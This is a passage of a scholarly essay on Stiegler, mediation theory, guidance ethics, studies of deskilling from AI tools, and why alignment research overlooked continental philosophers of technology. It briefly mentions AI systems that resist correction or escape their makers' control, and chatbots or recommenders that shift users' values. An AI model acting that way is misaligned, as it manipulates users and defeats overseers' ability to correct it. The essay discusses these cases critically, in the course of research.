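Stiegler died in August 2020. *Bernard Stiegler and the Internation Project* (Bishop, 2022) describes the international group that Stiegler had helped to start, which was trying to turn his ideas into an economic response to climate change. One contributor was Anne Alombert, a philosopher at the University of Paris 8, who also joined the National Digital Council, which advises the French government.

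Her policy work concerns recommendation algorithms, the programs that decide what users of a social network see. *De la recommandation algorithmique privée aux pratiques citoyennes et contributives* (Alombert, 2024) argues that the state should limit the power of platforms before it restricts people's use of screens. She wants the law to make networks such as TikTok accept outside recommendation systems. A user could then choose one run by a newspaper, a university or a group of jazz musicians, much as readers choose between *Le Figaro* and *L'Humanité*. Her example is Tournesol, an association whose volunteers rate videos for qualities such as reliability and importance. Its algorithm recommends videos based on those ratings instead of clicks. Although she does not name Stiegler, this puts his remedy into practice by returning to people a judgment that software had taken over.

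The documents make fairly clear how the idea reached an official report. In October 2023 President Macron launched the États généraux de l'information, a national consultation on the future of news, which heard Alombert and the economist Joëlle Toledano. The Conseil national du numérique's *Cultiver la richesse des réseaux* (2024) followed from that hearing. It described a social network as merely "a sum of functions", any of which outside companies could provide. It included moderation among these because X had fewer than 100 French-speaking moderators. The consultation's final report, *Protéger et développer le droit à l'information*, appeared in September 2024. Its eleventh proposal is a right to the "pluralism of algorithms", which would treat platforms as "sums of distinct functions" that users could obtain from different suppliers. It also mentions Tournesol.

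The sequence and the nearly identical wording are good evidence that the Council influenced the report, but weaker evidence that Stiegler did. The plan to separate a network's functions owes much to Maria Luisa Stasi, a lawyer at the free-speech organisation Article 19, and to the rules that once made France Télécom open its telephone lines to competitors. The official text justifies the proposal by the press law of 1881 and a 1947 law that guaranteed newspapers a place in kiosks. Stiegler's philosophy helps to explain why Alombert supported the measure, but someone who had never heard of proletarianization could accept every step of the argument for it.

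The proposal is not law either. The report advised France to seek changes when the European Union reviewed its rules on digital markets in 2026. Two weeks later, fifty people and organisations backed the idea in *Le Monde*, according to AI Forensics' *For Algorithmic Pluralism!* (2024). In June 2026 Alombert said that a parliamentary inquiry into TikTok had also taken it up, but she still called it a proposal. Even if it passes, few people may use it. The États généraux de l'information noted that most users had stayed on the big networks although alternatives existed. Someone who switches to a better algorithm but takes no part in the ratings also still leaves the judging to others.

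Alombert has since extended the argument to chatbots. She thinks they should not say "I", because the word encourages lonely people to treat a product as a companion. She is also wary of talk about alignment, because a company can align a chatbot with its own idea of good values and then sell it to teenagers who do not understand how it works. She would first ask whether anyone should offer teenagers such a service, and would study its side effects before release, as drug companies must. Alignment researchers could agree with all of this, since making a system do what its makers intend doesn't settle whose intentions should prevail. But her proposals do little about a system that escapes its makers' control.

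Her 2024 claim that generative models cannot produce anything improbable or original is harder to defend. She argued that they calculate the most probable sequence of signs, and so reinforce the average. But a probable continuation of an unusual request may itself be unusual. Developers also train models by rewarding correct solutions, which need not resemble common ones. She mentions a counterexample herself, the surprising moves that the program AlphaGo used to beat the best Go players.

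### What people can do when the machine is off

Stiegler's definition of proletarianization suggests a way to measure it, though he offered none himself. Researchers can take the machine away and test whether people perform worse than they did before they had it, or worse than others who never used it.

The closest test of whether people lose a skill they already had comes from four Polish clinics that began to use AI in colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The software marks suspicious growths on the doctor's screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared only examinations done without it, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after it.

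The doctors may have become less watchful after working with the software. However, the study did not assign patients at random, and the doctors may also have been more hurried, since the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the same later period, they found growths in 25.3 per cent of patients even with the software's help, below their earlier unaided rate, which suggests that something besides lost skill had changed. In randomised trials elsewhere, such software has generally raised detection. The software could be both remedy and poison if it helps doctors while it is on but leaves them weaker when it is off.

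In the study Alombert cites most, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT (2025) asked 54 people, mostly students, to write short essays in three sessions. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine and the third used neither. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just handed in, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. Scalp electrodes also recorded weaker connections between signals from different parts of the brain in the ChatGPT group.

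Only 18 people returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote unaided and those who had written unaided used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users again remembered little and showed weaker connections than the unaided group had by its third session. But the unaided group had by then written three times without help, and practice alone could explain the difference. Alombert and colleagues record her view that the study shows brain areas no longer being used, and that people used to ChatGPT found it much harder to write alone. She grants that the sample may not be representative, but she still claims too much. People who did not compose a sentence will struggle to quote it, and the recordings do not show that they had lost the ability to write.

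Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran a stronger experiment for Anthropic in early 2026. They randomly assigned 52 programmers, mostly junior, to learn an unfamiliar set of programming tools with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone then took a quiz without help, and the assistant group averaged 50 per cent while the others averaged 67 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Anthropic sells such assistants, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

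Scores varied with how people used the assistant. Those who handed over the whole task scored under 40 per cent, while those who asked it to explain ideas or the code it had written scored 65 per cent or more. This looks much like Stiegler's distinction between adaptation and adoption, but the programmers chose their own approach, and the more curious ones might have done better anyway. The quiz also came straight after a short task, so it did not measure skill after a year. The low scores reflect a failure to acquire new knowledge, not a loss of knowledge the programmers already had.

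In a larger trial that varied the tool's design, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils either no AI, an ordinary chatbot or a tutor that gave hints without revealing answers. The chatbot raised marks in practice sessions by 48 per cent, but in a later exam without it, its users scored 17 per cent lower than pupils who had never had AI. The tutor raised practice marks by 127 per cent and left exam results about the same as without AI. This is better evidence for Stiegler than any of the other three studies, because it supports his view that the same technology can help or harm depending on how people design and use it. It also supports Alombert's point that much of the remedy lies in the product, not only in the user's self-control.

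### Jargon, dates and gains in skill

Stiegler's vocabulary makes his work hard to follow. He called his programme "neganthropology", which combines "anthropology" with "negative entropy", meaning roughly the ability to create variety and order. Even admirers get confused, as when Bishop writes that human beings must escape their "neganthropic tendencies" and in the next paragraph presents neganthropic potential as a source of hope. The comparison with physics adds little, since Stiegler gives no way to calculate the entropy of a culture. But his central argument can be stated in plain words, and researchers have tested parts of it without using his terms.

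Stiegler's history is also selective. While factory workers were losing their crafts in the nineteenth century, most French people learned to read, and industry needed new skills from mechanics and engine drivers. Stiegler could answer that compulsory schools brought about mass literacy, which is the kind of institutional response he wanted. That is a fair reply, but it means the century also brought gains in knowledge, which his three stages leave out.

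Stiegler could also be careless with recent events. In a note on the financial crisis, he blames the dogmas that Alan Greenspan applied as head of the American central bank in the subprime era. He lists Bernard Madoff's chairmanship of the NASDAQ stock exchange and the decision not to rescue Lehman Brothers among the results. But Madoff had held that post in the early 1990s, and Greenspan had left office more than two years before Lehman failed. Greenspan did tell Congress in 2008 that banks had relied on models fed with data from good years, a point that would have supported Stiegler's argument much better.

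Evidence that people can gain skill from automated systems is the hardest to reconcile with Stiegler's account. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-service workers whose software suggested replies. Productivity rose by about 15 per cent, mostly among beginners, and workers who had used the system kept some of the improvement during outages. Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. The players made better and more original decisions after AlphaGo's victories.

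Stiegler could call both cases adoption, since the Go players study the machine's moves and then play without it. But if he applied the word only after seeing the result, his theory would fit any result. The theory makes a risky prediction only if it specifies in advance who will gain. One such prediction would be that people learn from a machine when they must later perform without it and have time to study what it did. The Go players meet both conditions. The customer-service workers had little time to study anything because they had to answer one caller after another, but many of them still improved.

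Stiegler's reply is stronger when it concerns groups. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories and let some of them use ideas from a language model. Readers rated the assisted stories as more creative, especially those by less inventive writers, so each writer had a good reason to accept the help. But as a group, the assisted stories were less varied.

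## Mediation theory in Dutch and international AI ethics

Mediation theorists hold that technologies help to shape what their users perceive, do and value, and they study these effects one device at a time. A driver who follows GPS directions may lose her sense of direction, as Stiegler feared, but the device also changes what she notices on the way and which streets she considers taking. The American philosopher Don Ihde (1934–2024) supplied the method, and Peter-Paul Verbeek, who taught for many years at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, applied it to ethics.

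Ihde called his approach postphenomenology. He argued, against Husserl and other earlier phenomenologists, that much modern experience has no original version untouched by science and its instruments. Verbeek (2008), in *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality*, gives the example of a radio telescope. It detects radiation that no eye can see, so the astronomer's picture is not a copy of a more direct view.

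Verbeek rejects Heidegger's advice to use technology only when it is unavoidable, because that advice treats technology as an intruder that ethics should keep out of human life. He also rejects the instrumental view, but he does not think technology is beyond people's control. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Technological Mediation of Morality* (2021) explains that everyone who designs or uses a device has some influence over its moral significance.

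### Four relations

In *Technology and the Lifeworld* (1990), Ihde distinguished four relations between a person and a device.

| Relation | What the user does | Everyday example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Embodiment** | Perceives the world through the device and hardly notices it | Spectacles | A hearing aid that uses a neural network to separate speech from noise |
| **Hermeneutic** | Reads the device to learn about the world | A thermometer | A program that scores a patient's risk of a heart attack |
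| **Alterity** | Deals with the device almost as if it were another person | A cash machine | A chatbot |
| **Background** | Lives with its effects without paying attention to it | Central heating | A spam filter |

A user's relation to a technology affects how they can discover its mistakes. Someone whose hearing aid garbles a word can ask the speaker to repeat it. A doctor who reads a risk score needs another test to compare it with, and hardly anyone looks for a message that a spam filter has deleted. One language model can have all four relations with a user in a day, so mediation theorists would find the question of whether language models are trustworthy too general. Verbeek has since added to Ihde's list, partly because smart glasses let the wearer see the street and read text about it at the same time.

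### The ultrasound scan

Verbeek's main example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. When he wrote, the Netherlands offered pregnant women a scan at around 11 weeks to date the pregnancy and estimate the risk of Down's syndrome, and another at 20 weeks to look for defects. Dutch law allowed abortion under certain conditions until the 24th week.

The ultrasound scanner turns echoes into a picture that somebody has to interpret, so the relation is hermeneutic. An 11-week fetus is about 8.5 centimetres long, but on the screen it looks as big as a newborn baby. It seems to float free of its mother's body, and once the scan shows its sex, the parents can call it by name, so they see a person. The software also measures the fetus for signs of disease, so they see a possible patient too. Because doctors can find a defect while abortion is still legal, the parents have to decide what to do about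 it. Even refusing the scan is a decision when most people accept it. Public Discourse quotes Verbeek as saying that his own child's scan had "reorganized the relations between our unborn child and ourselves".

Seeing the fetus as a person may discourage abortion, while seeing it as a patient may encourage it, so almost any abortion figures would fit the theory. As evidence of an effect, Verbeek cites a newspaper report that the 20-week scan seemed to have led to more abortions for minor defects such as a harelip. Mary Gatter and colleagues (2014) offer better evidence about the image alone, from more than 15,000 visits by women seeking abortions at clinics in Los Angeles. Of the women who chose to look at the scan, 98.4 per cent went ahead with the abortion, compared with 99 per cent of those who didn't look. Looking seemed to matter only for the few who had been less than certain. Most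 of the women in the study had made up their minds beforehand, so the result may not apply to couples who want a child, but it suggests that the image alone rarely changes a firm decision.

Verbeek is more convincing about the decisions that the test creates. The early scan gave only a probability of Down's syndrome. Parents who wanted certainty needed an amniocentesis, in which a doctor draws fluid from the womb with a needle. By his figures, the procedure caused a miscarriage in about one case in 250, often a higher risk than that of the syndrome itself. Since 2017 every pregnant woman in the Netherlands has been able to have a blood test instead, and far fewer now need an amniocentesis. The blood test removed most of that dilemma, but parents who receive bad news must still decide whether to continue the pregnancy.

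Verbeek concludes that moral agency is distributed over people and devices. The philosopher Aaron Smith had argued in 2003 that even very complicated situations always have a human "prime mover", however hard to find. Verbeek replies that this fails to take technology's moral importance seriously. But a scanner can influence a choice without being answerable for it, and people decided to offer every pregnant woman a scan four weeks before the legal limit. The ultrasound case supports Verbeek's claim that technology influences moral choices, but that claim does not require devices to share in moral agency.

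### Privacy and Google Glass

Devices may also change the standards by which people judge them. Verbeek borrows an example from the philosopher Gerard de Vries. Critics at first condemned anaesthesia on moral and theological grounds, but people today would condemn a surgeon who operated without it.

In *Ethics from Within* (2019), Kudina and Verbeek tried to observe such a change while it was happening. They studied online discussions of Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a small camera and display that Google released to selected testers in 2013. They examined what people meant by privacy when they argued about the device, rather than counting how many were for or against it, and found that people were expressing new meanings of the word. People had reason to do so because a wearer could film someone just by looking at them, without the warning of a raised camera.

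Kudina and Verbeek offer a modest way around Collingridge's dilemma, which is that society cannot foresee a technology's effects until the technology is hard to change. If people begin to rethink a value as soon as they can discuss a device, researchers can observe the change before the device is widely used.

The study's online commenters are not a representative sample, and without earlier interviews with them, nobody can tell how far their views had changed. Google stopped selling this version in January 2015, so it never became common enough to show whether the new meanings would last. The comments could also mean that people had always valued the same thing, such as not having strangers collect facts about them, and only now realised that it was at risk in the street. Similarly, patients had presumably always wanted less pain, and may have changed only their beliefs about whether anaesthesia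 was safe and permissible.

### A moving target for alignment

If technology changes values, developers who fit an AI system to people's present values are fitting it to something that will change. When values change for reasons other than the system itself, developers can keep asking people what they want and retrain the system. The problem is harder when the system changes the values it is supposed to serve.

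Suppose a user watches one video a month. He now rates a cooking video at 6 and a political quarrel at 3, but after watching one quarrel he would rate the next ones at 9. Over three months, cooking videos would score 6 + 6 + 6 = 18, and quarrels would score 3 + 9 + 9 = 21. A system that maximises the ratings he gives at the time will show him quarrels, and he will come to enjoy them. If its designers have it maximise his original ratings instead, quarrels score only 9 and it will show him cooking. But then it would never suggest an opera that he would dislike at first and love by the third month.

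Alignment researchers already study this problem. In 2024 Micah Carroll and colleagues published a mathematical framework in which people's reward functions change and an AI system can influence how they change. They compared eight definitions of alignment, which differ in how they treat a person's earlier and later values. Each definition either gave the system a reason to influence people in undesirable ways or made it too cautious to be very useful.

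Mediation theorists therefore cannot claim to have found something the field has missed, but they can contribute case studies of how the change happens. They also have a reason to doubt one tempting solution, using the values people had before technology influenced them, because they think people never had such values.

### Language models as mediators

Recent experiments can measure the influence of language models more directly than Kudina and Verbeek could measure the influence of Google Glass. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025) asked 118 people in India and the United States to write short texts on subjects such as a favourite food or festival, with or without suggestions from a language model. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans'. The model changed how people described their own culture, but the study showed this only in their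 writing and within a single session.

Kudina and Bas de Boer (2025) argue in *Large Language Models, Politics, and the Functionalization of Language* that the usual worry about chatbots, that they spread false information, is too narrow. They think people who rely on a chatbot may also, over time, lose the ability to engage critically with politics and act together. Their argument is philosophical and draws on Arendt and Foucault, and testing it would require long studies of citizens.

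In early 2026 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues published a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Two of them, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers used a program to look for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example because the chatbot told the user how to judge a partner's behaviour. About one conversation in 2,100 had a severe potential to distort value judgments. That is rare, but a popular chatbot has millions of conversations. Users also tended to rate the worrying conversations favourably, so a company that trains its model on such ratings may make the problem worse. The study measured only the potential for harm, since the researchers could not track whether users' values changed.

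### Guidance ethics

Verbeek turned his theory into a procedure with Daniël Tijink of ECP, a Dutch forum in which companies, public bodies and others discuss digital technology. Verbeek and Tijink (2019), in *Aanpak begeleidingsethiek*, call the method guidance ethics. They think most ethical debates start too quickly with whether to accept a technology, when the more useful question is how to use it well. A session has three phases:

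1. **Case.** Someone explains a particular technology and the setting in which people will use it, in terms that an outsider can follow.
2. **Dialogue.** The participants list everyone affected and then the possible effects, good and bad, without first judging how likely they are. They use this list to identify the values at stake.
3. **Options for action.** They propose changes to the technology, to its surroundings and to the way people use it.

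One of their examples is a program at the university hospital in Utrecht that uses clinical notes to estimate whether a psychiatric patient will become aggressive. To keep psychiatrists from trusting it blindly, designers could hide the estimate until the psychiatrist has entered her own. The hospital could also provide a "red button" that lets a patient have the estimate ignored, and train staff to explain the program.

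ECP's *Verslag van de workshop The Box en AI* (2020) describes a session at the university hospital in Leiden, commissioned by a health ministry programme. The hospital had given about 300 people a box of instruments to use at home, and the session dealt with patients recovering from heart attacks. These patients measured their blood pressure, weight and heart rhythm every day, and specialist nurses could not keep up with the data. The hospital was training an algorithm to advise the nurses which readings to look at first.

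Sixteen people met online for three hours, including two patients, two nurses, a cardiologist and a data scientist. They thought the algorithm might detect complications earlier, but worried that nurses would have less contact with patients and that patients would think about their illness too much. They chose quality of care, efficiency and autonomy as the most important values. Their proposals included checking some patients at random as well as those the algorithm selected, and letting patients use the box without AI. The staff member who had brought the case said this last option was new to her. The account ends with the session, so it is good evidence that the method produces useful proposals, but not that the hospital carried them out. ECP (2022) later published a manual for using the method in health care, with the ministry's support.

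### Verbeek at UNESCO

According to the University of Twente, Verbeek chaired COMEST, UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science and technology, from 2019 to 2021, after four years as a member. COMEST published a preliminary study of AI in 2019. In a transcript from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, Verbeek summarises the study by calling AI "a technology of the mind" that affects how people think, how they understand the world and what they choose, which is mediation theory in ordinary language.

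In March 2020 UNESCO appointed 24 experts to draft a Recommendation that built on the COMEST study, and Verbeek was a vice-chair of the group, according to IAMCR's *Ethics of artificial intelligence*. The group produced UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that September. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) records that government experts discussed the draft in April and June 2021. The member states adopted the Recommendation in November.

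The preamble of the Recommendation that UNESCO (2021) adopted mentions the new ways in which the use of AI "influences human thinking, interaction and decision-making". The first article is even closer to Verbeek, since it calls ethics "a dynamic basis for the normative evaluation and guidance of AI technologies". But the article also offers societies a basis for deciding whether to accept or reject AI technologies, the question that Verbeek and Tijink wanted to postpone. The Recommendation also says that it must always be possible to attribute responsibility to people or existing legal entities, which is closer to Smith's prime mover than to moral agency distributed over humans and machines.

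Another clause in the draft that UNESCO (2021) circulated in March says that ethical concerns "should not hamper innovation". The clause resembles guidance ethics, but many governments would have wanted it anyway.

The evidence for Verbeek's influence is stronger than a citation would be, because he helped lead both groups and had stated the preamble's idea two years earlier. But 23 other experts worked on the draft, governments negotiated over it, and many people who have never read Ihde think that AI influences decisions. A drafting record showing who proposed these sentences would settle the question. At most, the Recommendation contains mediation theory's general thesis and some of the language of guidance, and it does not use Ihde's relations.

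### Money and power

The most common objection to mediation theory is that it focuses on a device and its user and neglects the people who profit from the device. In *Through Google-Colored Glass(es)* (2020), Safiya Noble and Sarah Roberts describe Google Glass, which Kudina and Verbeek also discuss, as a tool for making money from the personal data of wearers and anyone they look at. Kudina and Verbeek's question about how the meaning of privacy changes is worth asking, but answering it does not establish who owns the recordings.

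Verbeek's account of ultrasound has a similar gap. Some laws require women to have a scan and be shown the images before an abortion. Catherine Mills argues in *Seeing, Feeling, Doing* that these laws force women to see the fetus as a being they are responsible for. Mills agrees with Verbeek that the image carries moral weight, but she also considers the legislators who use it for that purpose. Verbeek's proposal that people should deliberately choose how a scan affects them is of little use to a woman legally required to have one.

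Guidance ethics can also give companies too much influence over the discussion. Facebook, Microsoft and IBM belonged to the working group that helped develop it, and Facebook contributed its own news feed as a test case. The resulting options included removing fake accounts, working with fact-checkers, preparing rules on political advertising and teaching people to recognise false news. None of them would change a business that earns more when people spend longer on the site. Verbeek and Tijink recognise that platforms tend towards monopoly and that governments have to set conditions, but the method gives participants no power over a company that ignores their proposals.

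### When the answer should be no

Guidance ethics may also make it too difficult to refuse a technology. FutureLearn's course on Verbeek's approach calls it a "positive ethics", which looks for the conditions for what people want before setting limits on what they don't want. Verbeek and Tijink insist that participants can still conclude that a technology is incompatible with their values and should not be used.

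A second hospital session shows how hard that may be in practice. In December 2020 the Jeroen Bosch Hospital discussed an algorithm for predicting how long patients would stay after surgery. The participants worried that the hospital might send difficult patients elsewhere or favour profitable operations. ECP's *Verslag werksessie ‘Voorspellen postoperatieve ligduur’* (2021) lists no patients among them, and most clinicians were too busy with Covid-19 to come. Participants praised the session's positive focus because it had kept them from getting stuck on "fatal flaws". That focus helps if the flaws can be repaired, but a group made up mostly of project leaders and technical staff has little reason to look for flaws that can't be repaired.

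Earlier that year, in February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a system that combined data from government departments to flag people who might be committing welfare fraud. Officials had used it in poor neighbourhoods, and campaigners had sued the state. The court found that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. A guidance session might have raised the same objection, but it took a court to act on it. The European AI Act's short list of banned uses also reflects the view that some uses require a decision about whether to allow them before anyone discusses how to carry them out. Guidance ethics works best after that decision, for uses that the law permits and people can still change.

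### Catastrophe

Verbeek and Tijink expect people and technology to improve through small, continuing steps. This is sensible for a hospital algorithm, because nurses can notice its mistakes and the hospital can correct them. It does not work for a mistake that nobody survives, or for a system that resists correction. They also think that discussions of AI in general become relevant only when they affect practice. But a model that a company is still training could already be dangerous, even though it may have no patients or settled use to discuss. If the danger is extinction, it would affect everyone on Earth, and it is hard for a meeting of sixteen people to represent them all.

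Ihde's relations are still useful for studying how people recognise a danger. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a missile warning in 1983, was in a hermeneutic relation to the satellites, because he could not see the launch sites and had to judge a signal on a screen. People who supervise an AI system by reading its written account of its reasoning are in a similar position, and they too need an independent way to check what they read. A mediation theorist could help design a better display for either. The theory is much less help to a government deciding whether to keep the missiles, or whether to let a company build the AI system at all.

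## Why alignment research grew up without these authors

Mediation theorists found readers at UNESCO and in Dutch hospitals, but the founders of research on existential risk and AI alignment seem not to have drawn on their work or that of the older philosophers. This is despite the founders and the philosophers having subjects in common from the start.

### The citation record

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), the paper that introduced the term, has 104 references, none of them to Heidegger, Ellul, Anders, Jonas, Simondon, Dupuy or Stiegler. Bostrom himself wrote or co-wrote 15 of the cited works, and the economist Robin Hanson wrote or co-wrote eight. Others come from *Extropy*, a transhumanist magazine, and *Cryonics*, a magazine for people who hope to be frozen after death and revived by future doctors.

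Bostrom also read outside these circles. He cites Schopenhauer in German on whether it would be better not to exist, and he names two of his four kinds of disaster, bangs and whimpers, after T. S. Eliot's line about how the world ends. Dupuy took the title of his 2022 essay from the same line, so even a striking resemblance can come from a shared source. Bostrom also mentions the precautionary principle, but cites a handbook and an article in *Science* for it. He accepts what he regards as its core, that people must act on their best present estimate of a risk. He thinks stronger versions, such as those that shift the burden of proof, easily become too simple.

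Later reading lists have similar gaps. The *ai risk bibliography draft*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2012, includes the mathematician I. J. Good and the roboticist Hans Moravec in its entries for 1965 to 1997, but none of the seven. It does include Laszlo Versenyi, who had published a book on Heidegger in 1965, but only for an article on whether robots can be moral. The alphabetical list on the website Global Catastrophic Risks goes from six works by Bostrom straight to the letter L, omitting Dupuy, Ellul, Heidegger and Jonas. In his review of *Superintelligence*, Brundage (2015) compared the book with earlier literature, including a 2012 collection of essays and some journalistic books.

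The sample is small. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) alone has a bibliography of about twenty pages, and a full count would also have to cover *Human Compatible* (2019) by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, *The Precipice* (2020) by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. A writer may also know these thinkers without citing them. Mitcham's *Engineering Existential Risks* (2021) criticises Ord's book and cites none of the seven, although Mitcham knows Heidegger and Ellul well enough to have named their tradition.

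### Critics who noticed the gap

Kim Caspar Hecker's 2018 Cambridge dissertation, *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, describes how researchers on existential risk believed that almost no one else had worked on their subject. Bostrom had written in 2009 that recent years had produced only "three serious books and one major paper" on existential risk, and the astronomer Martin Rees made a similar remark in 2017. These remarks were fair by the field's own standards, since few people had tried to list and compare all the ways humanity might end. Hecker replies that Heidegger, Arendt and Anders had already written about the same change in the human situation, though they mainly wanted to understand it, while Bostrom and Rees wanted to prevent disasters.

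Hecker finds Heidegger less useful than Arendt and Anders. For Heidegger, even the wish to save the species expressed the will to mastery, so his philosophy gives no help to anyone who wants to prevent extinction. Arendt and Anders shared much of his criticism but also wanted people to act. An alignment researcher who started reading Heidegger might therefore have soon stopped.

Émile Torres, who once worked in the field and became one of its harshest critics, covers a longer period in *Human Extinction* (2023). Torres describes a series of moods in Western thinking about extinction. One began with nuclear weapons, when people realised that they could destroy themselves, and another began around 2000, when writers came to expect worse dangers from future technologies. Anders belongs to the nuclear mood and Bostrom to the later one, but their place in the same history does not show that Bostrom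 had read Anders.

In "The Existential Roots of Existential Risk," a chapter of *Calamity Theory* (2021), the literary scholars Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods complain that nobody in the field of existential risk discusses what "existential" means. They reject the split between analytic and continental philosophy as an excuse, because researchers in the field call their work interdisciplinary. But the split could still explain the omission.

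### Late translation

Late translation does not seem to explain why these authors were left out. By 2002 English readers could buy Ellul's main book (1964), Heidegger's lecture on technology (1977), Jonas's book on ethics (1984) and the first volume of Stiegler's *Technics and Time* (1998), but Bostrom cited none of them.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* came out in 1984, the same year as the English edition of Jonas. As The New York Review of Books recounts, Parfit argued that killing the last 1 per cent of people would be a far greater loss than killing the other 99 per cent, because it would also take away the whole future. Ord studied under Parfit at Oxford, so he could learn about the ethics of extinction without Jonas.

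Late translation does more to explain why alignment researchers overlooked Simondon and Anders, whose main books reached English readers in 2017 and 2025 respectively. Hecker had to translate some passages from Anders for the dissertation. But Anders published in *Dissent* in 1956, and his letters to the Hiroshima pilot appeared in English soon after he wrote them, so a determined reader could have found him.

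### Founders and institutions

In the 1990s Bostrom, Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote to the Extropians' mailing list, where people who wanted to overcome ageing and other human limits argued about future technology. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. In 2000 Yudkowsky, who had never attended university, co-founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bostrom was working at Yale when *Existential risks* appeared in a journal originally called the *Journal of Transhumanism*. He founded his Oxford institute only in 2005, so Oxford philosophy may explain some later reference lists but doesn't explain the one in *Existential risks*.

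If this explanation is right, researchers cited what people around them were reading, and people who trained elsewhere should be the ones who bring in other authors. The 2002 reference list fits the first prediction very well. The few alignment papers that mention Heidegger or Jonas fit the second, since their authors include a political theorist and an ethicist at a Jesuit university.

Computer scientists knew of Heidegger largely through Dreyfus, who had used his philosophy to argue that AI would fail. People who feared that AI would succeed therefore had little reason to read further.

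### Probability and singular events

The field's reliance on probability might also have kept it from drawing on these authors, since Jonas and Dupuy thought a catastrophe that can happen only once calls for different reasoning. Ord gives a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years, according to the review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Bostrom counts something as a risk if people have reason to assign it some probability, even if it later turns out to have been impossible. By this standard, the first atomic test was an existential risk because some physicists had worried that it would ignite the atmosphere.

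Bostrom suggests in a footnote that betting odds could illustrate what he means by a probability. But he adds that only a fool would bet on human extinction, because nobody would ever pay out, which illustrates the difficulty Dupuy raises.

The field paid attention to English-language writers who also disliked such calculations, so that dislike alone cannot explain why it left these authors out. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), the American journalist Jonathan Schell argued that nobody has the right to gamble with extinction, and that people should therefore treat the possibility of it as a certainty. This is very close to Jonas's position and not far from Dupuy's, and Ord recommends the book to his readers. Schell also drew on Arendt, so a little of the German tradition reached Ord through this American bestseller.

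### Subject and purpose

Alignment researchers study the goals of a machine, while Ellul wrote about a whole technical order. If that difference explains why they didn't use his work, we would expect them to have drawn on it when they wrote about competition and institutions.

Bostrom wrote about both in 2002. In one of his scenarios, most of what people value eventually disappears without any machine malfunctioning. Some of our successors, whom he calls hobbyists, spend part of their resources on activities that produce nothing, and others who put everything into production gradually displace them. A society could tax the producers to protect the hobbyists, but it would then lose to societies that did not. Bostrom thinks that perhaps only a single power, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence, could prevent this. Ellul's weaver faced the same kind of competition,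 but Bostrom reached the idea through evolutionary theory. *Gradual Disempowerment* returned to the subject in 2025, again without citing Ellul, so a difference in subject is a poor explanation for his absence.

The two groups also wanted different things. Transhumanists hoped to build the technologies they feared, and Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes humanity permanently ceasing to develop. Mitcham quotes Ord's similar view that a permanent freeze on technology "would probably itself be an existential catastrophe". People who think this will look for ways to make technology safe, whereas Jonas mostly advised restraint.

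The early researchers' wish to build AI probably made Jonas less attractive to them, but their shared circles explain more of his absence. If that wish had been the main reason, researchers who gave it up should have begun to need him. Yudkowsky once hoped to build a friendly superintelligence, but in their 2025 book he and Soares call for an international halt. They argue mainly from how companies train AI systems and from engineering failures such as Chernobyl, and their case does not depend on Jonas's work. These two, at least, changed their advice without needing a different philosophy.

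### Exceptions

Dupuy read some of the English-language work. He was citing Joy and Rees by 2005, and he discussed Bostrom's definition of existential risk in 2022. There is little sign that alignment researchers read him.

Heidegger appears briefly in the alignment paper *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), by Iason Gabriel, a political theorist at Google DeepMind, and Vafa Ghazavi. They argue that no large-scale technology is neutral, because each one makes some outcomes more likely and others less. They repeat the political theorist Langdon Winner's example of the planner Robert Moses, who built low bridges around New York that kept out buses and their poorer, mostly non-white passengers. Historians dispute whether Moses intended this. Gabriel and Ghazavi conclude that engineers share responsibility for such effects and should ask early whether to develop a technology at all.

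Gabriel and Ghazavi allow that Heidegger may be right that technology draws out possibilities nobody can fully foresee, but answer that people can foresee some of them. This is a good reply to a claim about foresight, but Heidegger's concept of enframing concerns how things show up for people now, which better forecasts would not change. Gabriel and Ghazavi's argument would be the same without Heidegger, so the citation is not evidence that he influenced it.

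Jonas matters more to Hou and Green (2023), in *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*. They complain that developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless without making clear what counts as help or harm. They propose five values that are more basic: survival, survival across generations, society, education and truth. Their case for survival relies on Jonas, who held that there can be no morality without human beings.

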